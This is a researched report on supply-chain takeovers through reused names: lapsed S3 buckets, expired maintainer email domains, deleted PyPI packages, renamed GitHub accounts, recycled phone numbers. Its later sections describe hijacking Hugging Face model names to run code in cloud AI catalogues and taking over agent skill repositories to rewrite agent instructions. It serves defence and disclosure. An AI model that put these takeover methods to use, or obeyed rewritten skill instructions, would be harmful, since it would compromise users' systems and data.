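watchTowr faced the same problem with its 150 buckets. It did not want to keep them forever, and releasing them after publishing the research would have been reckless. It handed almost all of them to Amazon, which blocked the names so that nobody could create them again. A few went back to their former holders, including buckets belonging to one of the VPN companies, where watchTowr already had contacts. It did not try this more widely because it is hard to be sure of reaching the right person in a company of 20,000, and handing a bucket to the wrong one could start the very attack that everyone wanted to prevent.

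In a statement printed in full in TechTarget's *WatchTowr warns abandoned S3 buckets pose supply chain risk*, Amazon said that its services were working as expected and that the problem arose when customers deleted buckets that other people's applications still used. It complained that watchTowr had done the research without telling the company. It recommended a feature from 2020 that lets a program specify which account it expects to own a bucket, so that S3 refuses the request if the owner has changed.

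Harris, watchTowr's chief executive, told TechTarget that he did not think such measures were relevant here, and he seems to be right. The check works only if the program sends the expected owner's account number with its request. The old installers, scripts and update tools in watchTowr's logs do not send it, and their authors can no longer change the copies on other people's machines. Amazon is right that customers caused the problem by deleting the buckets, but most of the people at risk were not those customers.

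Harris proposed that Amazon never let anyone register a bucket name that has been used before. He accepted that this might cause difficulties, for example for customers who want to move a bucket between accounts, and told The Record he would defer to Amazon on why it had not made the change.

A ban on reusing bucket names would also protect data that cloud services write to buckets. In June 2026 *The Global Namespace Risk*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, showed that services which automatically write logs or backups to a bucket may continue after someone else takes over its name. The researchers deleted buckets in their own test accounts, recreated them under the same names in another account, and received new data there from both Google and Amazon services. On Microsoft's cloud, which withholds a deleted name from other customers for several days, they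 could only redirect data within one organisation. In their main scenario an intruder deletes the bucket, but they note that a customer who deletes one and forgets the service writing to it would create the same risk. They had seen no real attacker use the technique. Google has since changed how its services connect to buckets, and Amazon's account-scoped names prevent such takeovers for customers who adopt them.

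## Accounts recovered through an expired email domain: the ctx package

In May 2022 somebody took over ctx, a small Python package, by buying the domain in its maintainer's email address. The maintainer had published ctx in December 2014 on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main registry for Python software, and had released nothing since. PyPI still recorded about 1,600 downloads a day.

PyPI's administrators reconstructed the takeover in Python Security's incident report, *Account Takeover and Malicious Replacement of ctx Project*, but could not tell when the domain had lapsed. On 10 May someone requested a password reset for the account, but the email presumably reached nobody. A new holder registered the domain on 14 May at 18:40 UTC. The password reset went through twelve minutes later, and the first altered version of ctx appeared 26 minutes after that.

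The altered code ran whenever a program used the package's main feature. Like the altered bignum file, it collected the computer's environment variables, and it sent them to a server the hijacker had set up. The hijacker uploaded 18 altered files in a week. On 21 May they deleted the clean version from 2014, and four minutes later they began uploading altered files under its version number with a suffix, so developers who had told their tools to use only the 2014 version number may not have been safe. The administrators advised developers to record each file's cryptographic fingerprint as well.

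People reported the takeover on 24 May, and by 10:07 UTC that day the administrators had removed every altered release and frozen the account. They also blocked the deleted package's name, ctx, so that nobody could register it and repeat the attack. They did not restore the 2014 version, because PyPI treats deletions as final.

The administrators estimated that the altered versions were downloaded about 27,000 times in ten days, compared with about 16,000 at the usual rate. They attributed most of the excess to mirrors, which are servers that copy the whole registry, and found no matching rise in requests from installation tools. Only one other project on PyPI listed ctx as a dependency. Probably far fewer than 27,000 people lost credentials, but only the hijacker's server could have recorded the number.

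Yunus Aydın, a student in Istanbul, then claimed responsibility and said it was research. He had paid $5 for the domain, according to The Hacker News (2022). In iTnews' *Student hacker behind ctx and phpass repo-jacking steps forward*, he described a program that gathered maintainers' email addresses to look for domains that were no longer valid. He said he had deleted the captured data. Even so, he could have proved his point by logging in and stopping there. Instead, his code collected strangers' credentials for ten days.

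### What the new holder of an email domain can reach

To deliver an email, a mail server looks up the recipient's domain in DNS and finds an MX record, which names the server that accepts the domain's mail. Whoever buys an expired domain can write a new MX record and create any address under the domain, including the old holder's. They don't get the old messages, but they receive everything that arrives from then on, including password reset links. Those links let them do whatever the old holder's accounts allow, which for ctx meant publishing software and on a chat service or payroll system would mean reading other people's messages or tax documents.

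The attacker doesn't have to guess a password or deceive anyone, and the reset looks ordinary to the service. A second login factor, such as a code from a phone app or a physical security key, blocks this attack because the reset replaces only the password. Codes sent by text message are weaker because phone companies give old numbers to new customers. The ctx account had no second factor.

PyPI has since made two-factor authentication compulsory, and every account active after 1 January 2024 has it. But the ctx maintainer had released nothing for more than seven years. An account inactive for that long would never have had to add a second factor, so the rule mostly protects accounts whose owners still use them.

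An attacker blocked by a second factor can also target the registry's support staff, who have to help people who lose their phones. In January 2022 the security researcher Matthew Bryant tested how npm's support staff would handle a blocked reset, as he described in *"Zero-Days" Without Incident* on The Hacker Blog. He had searched the maintainers of the 1,000 most popular npm packages and their dependencies for email domains that no longer worked. One was in the email address of a maintainer of ajv-formats, which had about 5 million installs a week, partly because the standard tool for building apps with Google's Angular framework included it.

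Bryant registered the domain and requested a password reset. npm refused and told him to contact support. He sent a deliberately plain message asking support to remove the block on the account, with no supporting story, and three days later they did. He logged in, confirmed that he controlled the package, published nothing, and gave the domain and account back to the maintainer. GitHub, which owns npm, declined to pay him a reward, saying that writing to support counted as social engineering (tricking people) and that it already had mitigations in place. The second claim is hard to accept, since support lifted the block after a routine request. Bryant suspected that npm had blocked the account only because emails to it had bounced.

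npm has since slowed down one kind of recovery. Under a rule that GitHub's *npm extends recovery-code security holds to all accounts* (2026) describes, anyone who signs in with a recovery code, the backup for a lost second factor, cannot publish or create access tokens for 72 hours. This helps if the real maintainer notices within three days. On an abandoned account the hold only delays the hijacker.

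### How many maintainers were exposed

Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?*, collected the public records of 1.63 million npm packages and extracted about 93,000 email domains. A bulk search at GoDaddy listed 5,346 as for sale. The team looked up a random 50 and found that 33 were not for sale, so they checked the whole list by hand. That left 2,818 domains, whose maintainers controlled 8,494 packages. The packages averaged 53,000 downloads a year, which is little by npm's standards, though Bryant's find shows that a group with a low average can include a very popular package.

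The true number could be higher or lower than 2,818. The bulk search may have missed domains that were for sale. But according to npm's *Threats and Mitigations*, a package's public record keeps the email address its maintainer had when publishing it, so some of these people had probably moved to another address. The researchers also couldn't see which accounts had two-factor authentication. JFrog, a software security company, did a separate count in *Npm Package Hijacking Through Domain Takeover* and found only 900 maintainers with a purchasable email domain, about 0.17% of the total. It left out expired domains that nobody could buy yet.

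Attackers can run the same search, because maintainers' addresses are easy to find. *Analyzing the Availability of E-Mail Addresses for PyPI Libraries* (2026) found at least one valid address for 79.1% of 754,413 Python packages. Hiding the addresses would make it harder for people who discover a security flaw to tell the maintainer privately.

### How registries check for expired domains

In their report on ctx, PyPI's administrators suggested monitoring users' email domains, but warned that this would mean more work for support staff. They introduced the check in 2025. PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) explains that if nobody renews an expired domain, it typically enters a 30-day redemption period, when the old holder can still recover it for a higher fee, and becomes available to anyone five days after that period ends.

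PyPI uses an outside service to look up the state of each domain. If a domain has entered redemption, PyPI marks the email addresses under it as unverified and stops sending them password resets. The checks run daily, but PyPI gives the interval as 30 days, which probably means it checks each domain about once a month. The redemption period is equally long, so a check should nearly always catch a lapsed domain before a stranger can register it.

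By mid-August 2025 PyPI had withdrawn verification from more than 1,800 email addresses. About 1,500 of those seem to have come from the first sweep, which would leave roughly 300 new cases in ten weeks.

The check does not detect a domain that changes hands without expiring, because PyPI assumes that both sides agreed to the transfer. This leaves a larger gap than PyPI's explanation suggests, because a domain that a registrar such as GoDaddy auctions after expiry never enters redemption and would look to PyPI like one renewed a little late. The buyer could then reset the password of any account that is registered to an address at the domain and has no second factor.

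PyPI advises users whose only email address is at their own domain to add a second one at a large provider such as Gmail, although some large providers have reissued old addresses to new users. It also warns that its staff may ask for proof from the user's other online accounts during a recovery. If those accounts use the same address at the expired domain, the hijacker can supply the proof.

npm also looks periodically for accounts whose email domain has expired or has broken MX records. It turns off password resets for them until the user logs in successfully or goes through account recovery.

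The Snap Store, where Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, distributes Linux applications, had a similar problem in January 2026. Alan Pope, a former Canonical manager, reported in *Malware Peddlers Are Now Hijacking Snap Publisher Domains* (2026) that criminals were registering publishers' lapsed domains and resetting their store passwords. They sent out updates that turned existing applications into fake cryptocurrency wallets. These asked for the user's recovery phrase, the list of words that gives full access to the money, and sent it to the criminals.

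Pope had identified two hijacked publishers and thought there were almost certainly more. Risky Bulletin's *Domain resurrection attacks come to Canonical's Snap Store* covered the same two cases, but it relied on Pope, so it does not independently confirm them. The same group had previously opened new accounts and published wallets under innocent-looking names. In *Report of fake crypto wallet (Exodus) snap(s)*, a thread on the store's forum, Canonical's team said it had begun reviewing every new application name by hand. Hijacking an old publisher avoids that review because the application's name already exists, and it also provides the long publishing history that users may look for.

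### Former employees of companies that have closed

Employees' work email addresses usually use their company's domain. *Millions of Accounts Vulnerable due to Google's OAuth Flaw*, written in January 2025 by Dylan Ayrey, who runs the security company Truffle Security, describes how he bought a failed startup's domain and re-created its employees' addresses. He could then get into their old accounts at ChatGPT, Slack, Notion and Zoom, and into personnel systems that held social security numbers.

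He did not need to reset any passwords because these services accept "Sign in with Google". When a user signs in this way, Google sends the service details that include the user's email address and their company's domain. A service that checks only those two details cannot tell a former employee from a stranger who has set up the same address. Some services also let anyone with an address at the right domain join the company's workspace and see its members, so the newcomer can learn which other addresses to re-create.

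Ayrey estimated that more than 10 million accounts were at risk. He used a business database to find over 100,000 failed startups whose domains were for sale, and guessed that each company had ten employees and used ten services. He does not seem to have allowed for his own statement that only half of startups use Google for email, and some services will have closed accounts when the company stopped paying. The test on one domain proves that the method works but gives little evidence of how often it would.

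Google also sends the service an identifier called "sub", which is unique to each Google account. A re-created account would have a different one, so a service that checked it could turn the stranger away. Ayrey says services can't rely on it, quoting an unnamed engineer at a large technology company who found that the identifier changed in about 0.04% of logins, enough to lock out hundreds of real users a week. He asked Google to add a permanent identifier for each user and another for each company workspace.

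Google at first declined to act. After a security conference accepted Ayrey's talk, Google reopened the case in December 2024, paid him $1,337 and told him a fix was on the way. It later told SecurityWeek, which published *Google OAuth Flaw Leads to Account Takeover When Domain Ownership Changes*, that no fix was necessary because "sub" already is the permanent identifier he wanted, and that it had seen no evidence to the contrary. It said companies should close their outside accounts before they shut down, and it changed its documentation to tell developers never to identify users by email address.

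The dispute is about why the identifier changed in that 0.04% of logins. A service would see a changed identifier whenever a company deleted an employee's Google account and made a new one with the same address, so the check may have correctly flagged some of those logins. Neither side has published data that would settle it. Services could ask the few users whose identifier has changed for further proof, instead of simply locking them out or letting them in. Former employees can do very little, because they lost access to the accounts when they left.

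Public services, like failed startups, also let domains lapse. In Belgium, the ethical hacker Inti De Ceukelaire bought 107 expired domains that had belonged to police zones, hospitals and other public services, for €8 each. They gave him access to 848 professional email addresses, according to Outpost24's *How to track down your expired domain names before hackers do*. In a smaller test, *Expired Domain Dumpster Diving*, published by the SANS Technology Institute, followed five expired domains for six weeks and found that the captured data could be used to access the previous owners' accounts.

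### Mail sent to a forgotten server

Mail records can go stale, as Benedictine University's nameserver records did. watchTowr's *The Perils of Expired Domains* describes organisations that moved their mail to a large cloud provider but left the old mail server in their MX records, often with a higher priority than the new one. The old server was on a separate domain, which had since expired. Senders' systems tried the old server, failed, and delivered to the new one, so nobody noticed.

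Anyone could have registered the old server's domain for about $8 and received the organisation's current email, including password reset links. The full title includes "We're Reading Your Email", but watchTowr describes only what an attacker could do and does not report reading any email. It found the records among its own clients, for whom it tracks more than 200,000 domain and subdomain names, and does not say how many were affected.

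PyPI's check would not catch this problem because the domain in the email address is still active. npm's check for broken MX records might catch it, but only until someone registers the missing mail server's domain and the record works again.

### Package names that belong to whoever holds a domain

Maven Central ties Java publishing names to domains, and someone who buys an abandoned domain may not need the old maintainer's mailbox to take over the name. In January 2024 the mobile security company Oversecured converted the registry's publishing names into 26,163 domains and found that 3,710, about 14%, were available to buy directly or at auction. Oversecured's *Introducing MavenGate* argues that the buyer could either ask the registry's support staff to hand over the name or claim it at a second registry where nobody had used it.

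Oversecured tested the second method on its own package name. It published version 1.0 of a harmless package on Maven Central and versions 1.0 and 1.1 on another registry, JitPack. When a project's settings included both registries, the Android development tool suggested upgrading to 1.1, which came from JitPack even if Maven Central was listed first. Maven Central cannot prevent this by itself because the false package is on another registry. Developers can protect themselves by checking signatures, but Oversecured found that the default settings don't check anything and that many publishers, including Google, did not sign their packages.

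Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, replied that its existing checks stopped most of these attacks. It said it had disabled accounts linked to expired domains and that its staff review any attempt to take over an existing name. The May 2026 study by Thottungal Valapu and colleagues gives a way to test how well these checks work. They listed 31,853 publishing names based on domains and dated each from its first package. To find out whether each domain had since changed hands, they combined current registration records with daily lists of active domains and their own daily DNS lookups. They counted a gap of 80 days or more as an expiry, because a lapsed domain usually takes about that long to disappear.

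For 4,842 names the original registration had ended, typically 3.5 years earlier. The team could date the ending for 4,053 of them:

| What happened after the domain registration ended | Names |
|---|---|
| Nobody published anything new | 3,506 |
| Someone published, and nobody had re-registered the domain | 257 |
| Someone published, and a re-registration had taken place, but no new version followed it | 76 |
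| Someone published after the re-registration | 214 |

Nobody bought the domains behind the 257 names in the second row, so a domain buyer can't have published under them. Most probably belong to original developers who stopped paying for a domain and kept publishing. The same may be true of some of the 214, and some holders may have bought back their own lapsed domains. Identifying an actual takeover would require comparing the signing keys and contents of old and new versions, which the team has not done. The method also misses domains that one owner sold to another. Still, some of the publishing dates from 2026, two years after Sonatype said it had disabled such accounts, so it seems to have missed some.

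Sonatype blocked at least one maintainer who had never lost his domain. His post, *MavenGate gets it all wrong and hurts open source* (Day-to-day stuff, 2024), describes how his account was blocked because his domain was on Oversecured's list, and how he got back in by proving that he held both the domain and his signing key. Sonatype's chief technology officer, Brian Fox, apologised in a comment under the post and said the company had flagged every domain on the list because attackers tend to move quickly once a weakness is public.

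Strict enforcement also shuts out projects that have lost their domain. GraphFrames, a data analysis package, has published releases under one name for nearly ten years. A maintainer posting online as Sem wrote that Sonatype would not let him register that name because he did not control the matching domain. He could move the project to a name based on its GitHub account, but then all its users would have to change their code, and years of tutorials would point to the old name.

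## Package, repository and model names reused after deletion: the Revival Hijack

Someone can sometimes take over a PyPI package without controlling the old maintainer's account or domain. When a developer deletes a project, PyPI immediately frees its name for any other user to register. JFrog's *Revival Hijack* describes how this worked in 2024, when the only safeguard was a message warning the developer about the consequences of deletion.

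JFrog tested the method on its own package. One account published version 1.0.0 and then deleted the project, and a second account published different code under the same name as version 4.0.0. On a computer that still had the first package, pip, Python's standard installer, listed 4.0.0 as an ordinary update. When the researchers ran the update, pip replaced the first package with the second account's without warning.

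JFrog counted about 120,000 deleted names that anyone could claim. After it removed spam and malware and kept only packages with more than 100,000 downloads or more than six months of activity, about 22,000 remained. That filter is generous, since a package with hardly any users could pass it if it stayed active for seven months. Developers were deleting about 309 packages a month, often because they could no longer maintain them or had rewritten them under another name.

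In late May 2024 JFrog registered the most downloaded of these names and uploaded an empty package under each. It numbered them version 0.0.0.1 so that computers with an old copy would not install the empty package as an update. Over three months the empty packages received almost 200,000 downloads. One package, jaydebeapi3, accounted for 178,359 of them, because an add-on for the programming editor IntelliJ kept recommending it over a similarly named package that was still maintained. The next nine packages had about 21,600 downloads in total.

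Some of these downloads must have come from mirrors, as with ctx. But mirrors copy every package alike, and the tenth most downloaded name had only 395 downloads. Mirrors can therefore explain at most a few hundred downloads per package, so most of the jaydebeapi3 downloads were probably real installations. The count leaves out computers that an attacker holding the name could have reached by choosing a high version number.

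An attacker had already used the method on pingdomv3, a package for a website-monitoring service. The package's author had last updated it in 2020. On 27 March 2024 the author released a version whose only purpose was to tell users to stop using the package, and three days later deleted the project. Almost immediately, an account named Jinnis registered the name and published the original code as version 1.0.0. On 12 April Jinnis added hidden code that checked whether it was running on Jenkins, a system for building and testing software. If it was, the code fetched instructions from a server and ran them. JFrog's scanners detected the change that day, and PyPI removed every version and banned the name. The server sent JFrog only empty replies, so the attacker's aim remains unknown.

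The author of pingdomv3 had tried to act responsibly, and would have protected users better by leaving the package in place with its warning.

JFrog asked PyPI to stop anyone from reusing a deleted name. PyPI replied that its community had discussed this since 2022 without reaching a conclusion, and that it already prevented people from replacing a specific version. CERT.at (2026), Austria's computer emergency team, reported that deleted names could still pass to new users, citing umap, which someone tried to hijack after its author removed it.

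### Renamed accounts on GitHub

GitHub identifies each repository (a project's code and its history) by an account name and a project name. Suppose the account "oldname" has a repository called "maps" and its holder renames the account "newname". GitHub then redirects requests for oldname/maps to newname/maps. Anyone can now register "oldname". The redirect continues until that person creates a repository called "maps", after which every old link leads to that person's code. The old links work right up to the switch, so users get no outage to warn them, as they might with an expired domain.

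Since 2018, GitHub has protected popular projects by retiring their old names. A stranger can still take the old account name, but cannot create a repository there under a retired project name. GitHub retires the name of any repository that people cloned (copied) at least 100 times in the week before its owner gave up the account name.

Researchers have found several ways around this protection. According to a timeline from Checkmarx (2022), GitHub reported in March 2022 that it had fixed the first bypass, but Checkmarx found in May that the bypass still worked. Later that month, someone used it against phpass, a PHP package for handling passwords. MITRE attributes that attack to the person who took over ctx, and records that the altered code stole API keys and passwords in the same way.

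Checkmarx reported a fourth bypass in March 2023, which GitHub fixed by September. The attacker created a repository and renamed their own account to the victim's old name at almost the same time, and GitHub's check missed the combination. According to Checkmarx's *Persistent Threat*, more than 4,000 packages for Go, PHP, Swift and other languages relied on renamed accounts and would be exposed if another bypass were found.

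Many names have no protection against reuse. In *Supply Chain Insecurity*, Schmidt, Gegenhuber and colleagues (2026) examined CocoaPods, a tool iPhone app developers use to add ready-made components (libraries) to their apps. CocoaPods stores only a description of each library and fetches the code from elsewhere, mostly GitHub. Of the 83,632 GitHub repositories its descriptions referred to, 5,056 (6%) were under abandoned account names.

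To find out which of these a stranger could claim, the team registered old account names by hand and typed each project name into GitHub's form for creating a repository. The form shows whether GitHub has retired the name, and the redirect keeps working unless someone submits the form. The team could have claimed 186 of 236 repositories with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). The paper counts all 5,056 as vulnerable, although the team tested only 267. GitHub's rule protects popular projects, so the share that a stranger could claim may well be higher among the untested repositories.

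Among the vulnerable repositories, 42 had more than 1,000 stars. The team suspects that their owners renamed them before they became popular. The rule is based on a short period before the change, so it doesn't protect the old name of a project that moves while it is small and becomes popular later. The rule can also miss popular Go projects, which may have few clones on GitHub because Go tools usually download code from a central copy, according to the security company VulnCheck in a news report reproduced by the vulnerability database Vulners.

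The risk for app users is smaller than these totals suggest. Of 9,212 iPhone apps, 80 (0.9%) used a library at one of the abandoned GitHub addresses. An attacker would also have to wait for the developers to download the library again, because CocoaPods keeps local copies. However, three of the 80 apps had Android versions with more than 100 million installations each.

GitHub told the team that it redirects old links on purpose, protects popular repositories and warns users who rename or delete an account. Schmidt and colleagues want it to retire every project name an account has used, or else end the redirects so that broken links alert people. CocoaPods' maintainers planned to stop accepting changes to their central list from December 2026. That would prevent attackers from publishing through hijacked maintainer accounts, but nobody could then correct an old GitHub address in the list.

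AI coding tools may add new references to old addresses, even years after the holders have moved. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) warns that a language model writing automation files for GitHub may give a plugin's former location.

### AI models with deleted authors

Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, also identifies each model by its author's account name and a model name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, showed that anyone can register a deleted author's account name and upload a new model under the old name. If the author deleted the account without transferring the model, programs that use the model get an error until someone does this. If the author first transferred the model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests to the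 new location, so users see no interruption before the takeover.

Replacing a model can do more than produce bad answers, because a model's repository may contain code as well as the numbers that make up the model. Saraf and Balassiano looked for abandoned names in the catalogues from which cloud customers choose models to run:

- **Google's Vertex AI** still listed models as verified for use after their authors had left Hugging Face. The researchers registered one author's name and uploaded a model that opened a connection back to them. When Vertex AI ran it, they gained control of a container, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the customer's cloud.
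- **Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry** had the same weakness. There the researchers' model obtained the permissions of the service running it, which gave them a first foothold in the customer's Azure environment.
- **Kaggle**, Google's data science site, also offered several models with reusable names.

The researchers removed their hostile models after each test. They found thousands of open-source projects that referred to reusable names, sometimes as a default setting that a user might never look at.

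The researchers reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue daily and blocks models whose authors have disappeared. This should catch most abandoned names, but if a stranger registered one between two scans, the author would appear to exist again. The researchers also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but describe no change by either. In September 2025 they wrote that the risk remained.

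### Agent skills that point to abandoned repositories

A skill is an add-on for an AI agent, made up of a file of instructions in ordinary language and often scripts that the agent can run. Someone who takes over a skill's address can change what an agent does just by rewriting the instructions, but an installed copy stays the same until someone downloads the skill again.

In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 different skills from GitHub and three online marketplaces. ClawHub stores the skills itself, but Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory's command-line tool download them from their authors' GitHub repositories, so a renamed account can expose users. The team looked for repositories at risk in this way that had at least five stars, and tested them with the unsubmitted GitHub form.

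Seven repositories were open to takeover, and 121 skills depended on them. Skills.sh listed 77 of these skills and SkillsDirectory listed 44. The median exposed skill on Skills.sh had 25 downloads, and the most popular had 2,032. The researchers kept the old account names so that nobody else could take them, and recommended that the marketplaces store the skills themselves.

This is about one skill in 2,000, but the true number is probably higher, because the team did not test the many skill repositories with fewer than five stars. Dead links are much more common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports that in December 2025, about two months after Claude Code introduced skills, 7,353 of the skills in an initial crawl of two marketplaces (17.3%) led to deleted repositories. Most of these may be safe for now, because a stranger cannot re-create a deleted repository until its owner renames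 or deletes the account.

### The Clawdbot handles

ClawHub serves OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can install software, read and answer email and run commands on its user's computer. Its developer, Peter Steinberger, first called it Clawdbot. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked him to change the name, and the project chose Moltbot after a community vote.

Strangers took the old names during the change. According to It's FOSS's *What is this Clawdbot, Err Moltbot, Everyone's Screaming About?*, someone took the @clawdbot handle on the social network X. Steinberger panicked and made a mistake while renaming his GitHub account, and cryptocurrency scammers took that username too. TechRadar's *Moltbot briefly becomes the internet’s favorite AI chatbot after chaotic rebrand* describes a wave of stolen handles and fake crypto tokens. Protos' *Clawdbot creator Peter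 Steinberger* reported that the token had lost 96% of its value in 24 hours. By then Steinberger had recovered the GitHub name, and the project expected to recover its X account a day later.

Other people registered lookalike domains and copied the project's repository while posing as Steinberger. Malwarebytes' *Clawdbot’s rename to Moltbot sparks impersonation campaign* (2026) found the copy clean, but warned that whoever controlled it could add malicious code later. The project has since changed its name again, to OpenClaw.

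Steinberger lost the names because he gave them up while many people were watching, not because he had neglected anything. On GitHub, a developer can reduce this risk by registering the old account name again immediately after the change and leaving the account empty. Tests by Schmidt and colleagues show that this does not break the redirects. The name is still free for a moment, which may be long enough for someone else to take it if the project is famous.

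### Pinning to a name or to a content hash

Developers can protect themselves by pinning a component, which means specifying exactly which one their program should use. If they pin only the name, the program accepts whatever the current holder of that name provides. Pinning the component's content hash, a cryptographic fingerprint of its contents, is safer, and PyPI's administrators recommended it after the ctx takeover.

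Suppose the account "alice" publishes a file called "greeting" that contains only the word "hello". Its SHA-256 hash begins 2cf24dba. One program requests the file by name alone, as alice/greeting, and another also specifies the full hash. Alice then gives up her account name, and a stranger takes it and publishes a "greeting" file that contains "hello world", whose hash begins b94d27b9. The first program accepts the new file, but the second refuses it because the hash doesn't match. To get past that check, the stranger would need a different file with the same hash as the original, and nobody has published a practical way to make one.

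Pinning a version number gives weaker protection than pinning a hash. On PyPI, someone who takes over a deleted name can reuse an old version number for a different file, and on GitHub they can attach an old version label to new code. Apple's Swift Package Manager records a hash, but if the label moves to other code, the next build records the new hash. CocoaPods usually calculates its checksum from a library's description, not its code, so it would miss a replacement at the same address.

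Few developers pin by hash. Schmidt and colleagues found 673 public projects that used a CocoaPods library at an abandoned GitHub address, and a hash protected only two of them. Apple discourages pinning by hash in its own tool. For AI models, Saraf and Balassiano recommend specifying the exact revision, which Hugging Face's software allows, or keeping a private copy. Some tools now reduce the risk by default. For example, version 12 of npm, released in July 2026, refuses to download components from GitHub or other outside addresses unless the developer allows it.

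Pinning a file to its hash does not show that the original file was safe, and when the developer updates the pin, the new file comes from whoever holds the name at that time. Someone also has to make those updates. An AI agent whose components are all pinned but whose operator is gone will keep loading the same skills and models, including any later found to have security flaws, and may stop working if a pinned file disappears.

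## Phone numbers passed to new subscribers: the Princeton study

Mobile phone numbers also pass to strangers, because phone companies deliberately reassign them. US subscribers disconnect about 35 million numbers a year, and carriers give most of them to new customers after a waiting period. Many online services text a code to users who log in or forget a password, which has turned phone numbers into "de facto identity documents" (Krebs on Security, 2021). If the previous holder forgets to change the number on an account, the new subscriber receives the codes.

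In *Security and Privacy Risks of Number Recycling at Mobile Carriers* (2021), Lee and Narayanan of Princeton measured how many recycled numbers were still linked to someone's accounts. In 2020 they opened a prepaid account at each of the two largest US carriers, Verizon and T-Mobile. Both carriers let customers change their number on a web page that showed the available numbers in full. The researchers recorded these numbers without taking any.

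The researchers then had to tell recycled numbers from ones nobody had ever used. The first six digits of a US number identify a block, usually belonging to one carrier. In a new block the available numbers tend to be consecutive, while in an old block they are scattered among numbers still in use. The researchers therefore treated a block as recycled if no two of its available numbers were within 10 of each other. At Verizon they checked 875 random blocks, found available numbers in 77, and identified 159 numbers that looked recycled. At T-Mobile they found 1,438 such numbers and picked 100 at random. The study's main results come from these 259 numbers.

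The researchers confirmed that 215 of the 259 numbers (83%) had belonged to someone before. They had deliberately looked in old blocks, so this share does not represent all available numbers. They estimated that about 1 million of Verizon's 1.8 million available numbers were recycled, though the true figure could be between 420,000 and 1.6 million.

### Accounts and leaked passwords

To find linked accounts, the team typed each number into the account recovery pages of six large websites: Amazon, AOL, Facebook, Google, PayPal and Yahoo. These pages show whether an account exists for a number, and the researchers went no further than this check. They also searched two services that sell personal details, and checked whether any email address they found had appeared in a known password leak.

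| What the researchers found | Numbers, out of 259 |
|---|---|
| Personal details, such as a previous holder's name | 171 (66%) |
| An account on at least one of the six websites | 171 (66%) |
| An account on a website where control of the number could be enough to get in | 100 (39%) |
| An account on one of the six websites, and an email address from a password leak | 100 (39%) |

The matching totals are a coincidence, and the rows describe different groups of numbers that partly overlap.

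The researchers did not enter any of the accounts behind these figures. They had tried the text-message route only on new accounts of their own, and they acknowledge that websites may ask for more proof when an account has a history. For 68 numbers they were confident that the account was open to takeover, because Yahoo and AOL offered no safer setting. The result for leaked passwords is weaker, because the team did not obtain any passwords and people who had changed theirs since the leak would have been safe. However, the team checked only six websites, and a 2017 study put the average number of accounts per user at 150, so many of the other numbers may have led to accounts elsewhere.

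### How a takeover by text message works

*Phone number recycling investigation*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, describes how one of its journalists nearly took over a stranger's Facebook account by accident. The journalist had forgotten a Facebook password and entered a mobile number on the recovery page. Two profiles appeared, the journalist's own and that of a stranger who had once held the number. To take over the stranger's account, the journalist would have had to click on her picture, enter a code texted by Facebook and choose a new password. The journalist wrote to warn her instead.

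A second login factor would have protected the ctx account, but it may not stop someone who controls the phone number, because the factor is often a text message sent to that number. In 2020, Amazon, AOL, PayPal and Yahoo let users rely on text messages for both password resets and the second factor, so the new subscriber could receive everything needed to log in. Google and Facebook did not allow password resets by text on accounts that used texts as the second factor, so an attacker would also have needed the old holder's password, perhaps from a leak.

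An attacker can check which available numbers are linked to online accounts before taking one. Lee and Narayanan put the cost of the phone accounts and search services at under $100. An attacker could also target a particular person. For example, people sometimes change their number to get away from an abusive partner, who can call the old number, learn that it is out of service and wait for it to become available.

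### How SIM swapping differs

In SIM swapping, a fraudster persuades a carrier to move someone's number to a SIM card the fraudster controls, and then receives the same codes that a new subscriber to that number would. *Security policy audits* (2022), an overview of related Princeton research, reports that the team attempted 50 swaps and succeeded in 39, including all 30 at the three largest US carriers.

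Unlike the former owner of a recycled number, the victim of a SIM swap is still using the number and can notice the takeover. In September 2025, a British woman saw a text thanking her for requesting a swap and called Vodafone at once, according to Which?'s *Mobile networks must step up to prevent Sim-swap fraud*. She still waited 10 days to get her number back, while the scammers intercepted codes from her bank and email provider.

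Someone who gave up a number months ago sees nothing unusual, and the carrier has no mistake to reverse, because the new subscriber is the rightful holder. Carriers can make SIM swaps harder by checking customers' identities properly, but these checks don't help with recycled numbers, because the new subscriber doesn't impersonate anyone to get the number.

### What reached the researchers' phones

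In the second part of the study, between November 2020 and January 2021, the team obtained 200 recycled numbers and held each for a week, using 20 phones. They received 1,491 calls and texts. To protect the previous holders, they recorded only the sender and the time, then deleted the messages.

Nineteen of the numbers (9.5%) received sensitive calls or messages. Six got login codes or calls from services such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp, and 14 got messages likely to contain personal information, from pharmacies, hospitals, schools and banks. The researchers call this a conservative estimate because they monitored each number for only a week. But they chose only numbers with an account on one of the six websites. About a third of the recycled numbers in the first part of the study had no such account, so the rate for randomly chosen recycled numbers might be somewhat lower than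 9.5% over the same week.

The messages matter because an ordinary customer with no plan to attack anyone learns from them which service the previous holder has an account with.

### What the carriers changed

Before the study, customers had little chance of finding out how soon their old number would go to someone else. The researchers called each carrier's customer service 13 times to ask, and the answers ranged from one hour to a year at T-Mobile and from a week to four months at Verizon.

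In December 2020, after seeing the research, Verizon and T-Mobile added the minimum waiting period to their support pages, along with a reminder to update online accounts. T-Mobile also changed its staff manuals. The reminder helps only people who read it and remember every account that has the number. By mid-November, Verizon had also stopped prepaid customers from listing all the free numbers in a block, which was probably more useful against large-scale attacks.

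Lee and Narayanan advise people to transfer an unwanted number to a cheap "parking" service instead of cancelling it. Parking gives them more time to update their accounts. Someone who has already lost a number usually can't park it. When the holder stops paying for parking, the number goes back to the original carrier for reuse.

### The reassigned numbers database

The US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), had already acted on recycled numbers, but to reduce unwanted calls. In December 2018 it ordered the creation of a reassigned numbers database and set a minimum wait of 45 days before a number could be reused, partly so that each month's disconnections would be in the database by then. The database opened to callers in November 2021, according to the FCC's *RND Launch* (2021).

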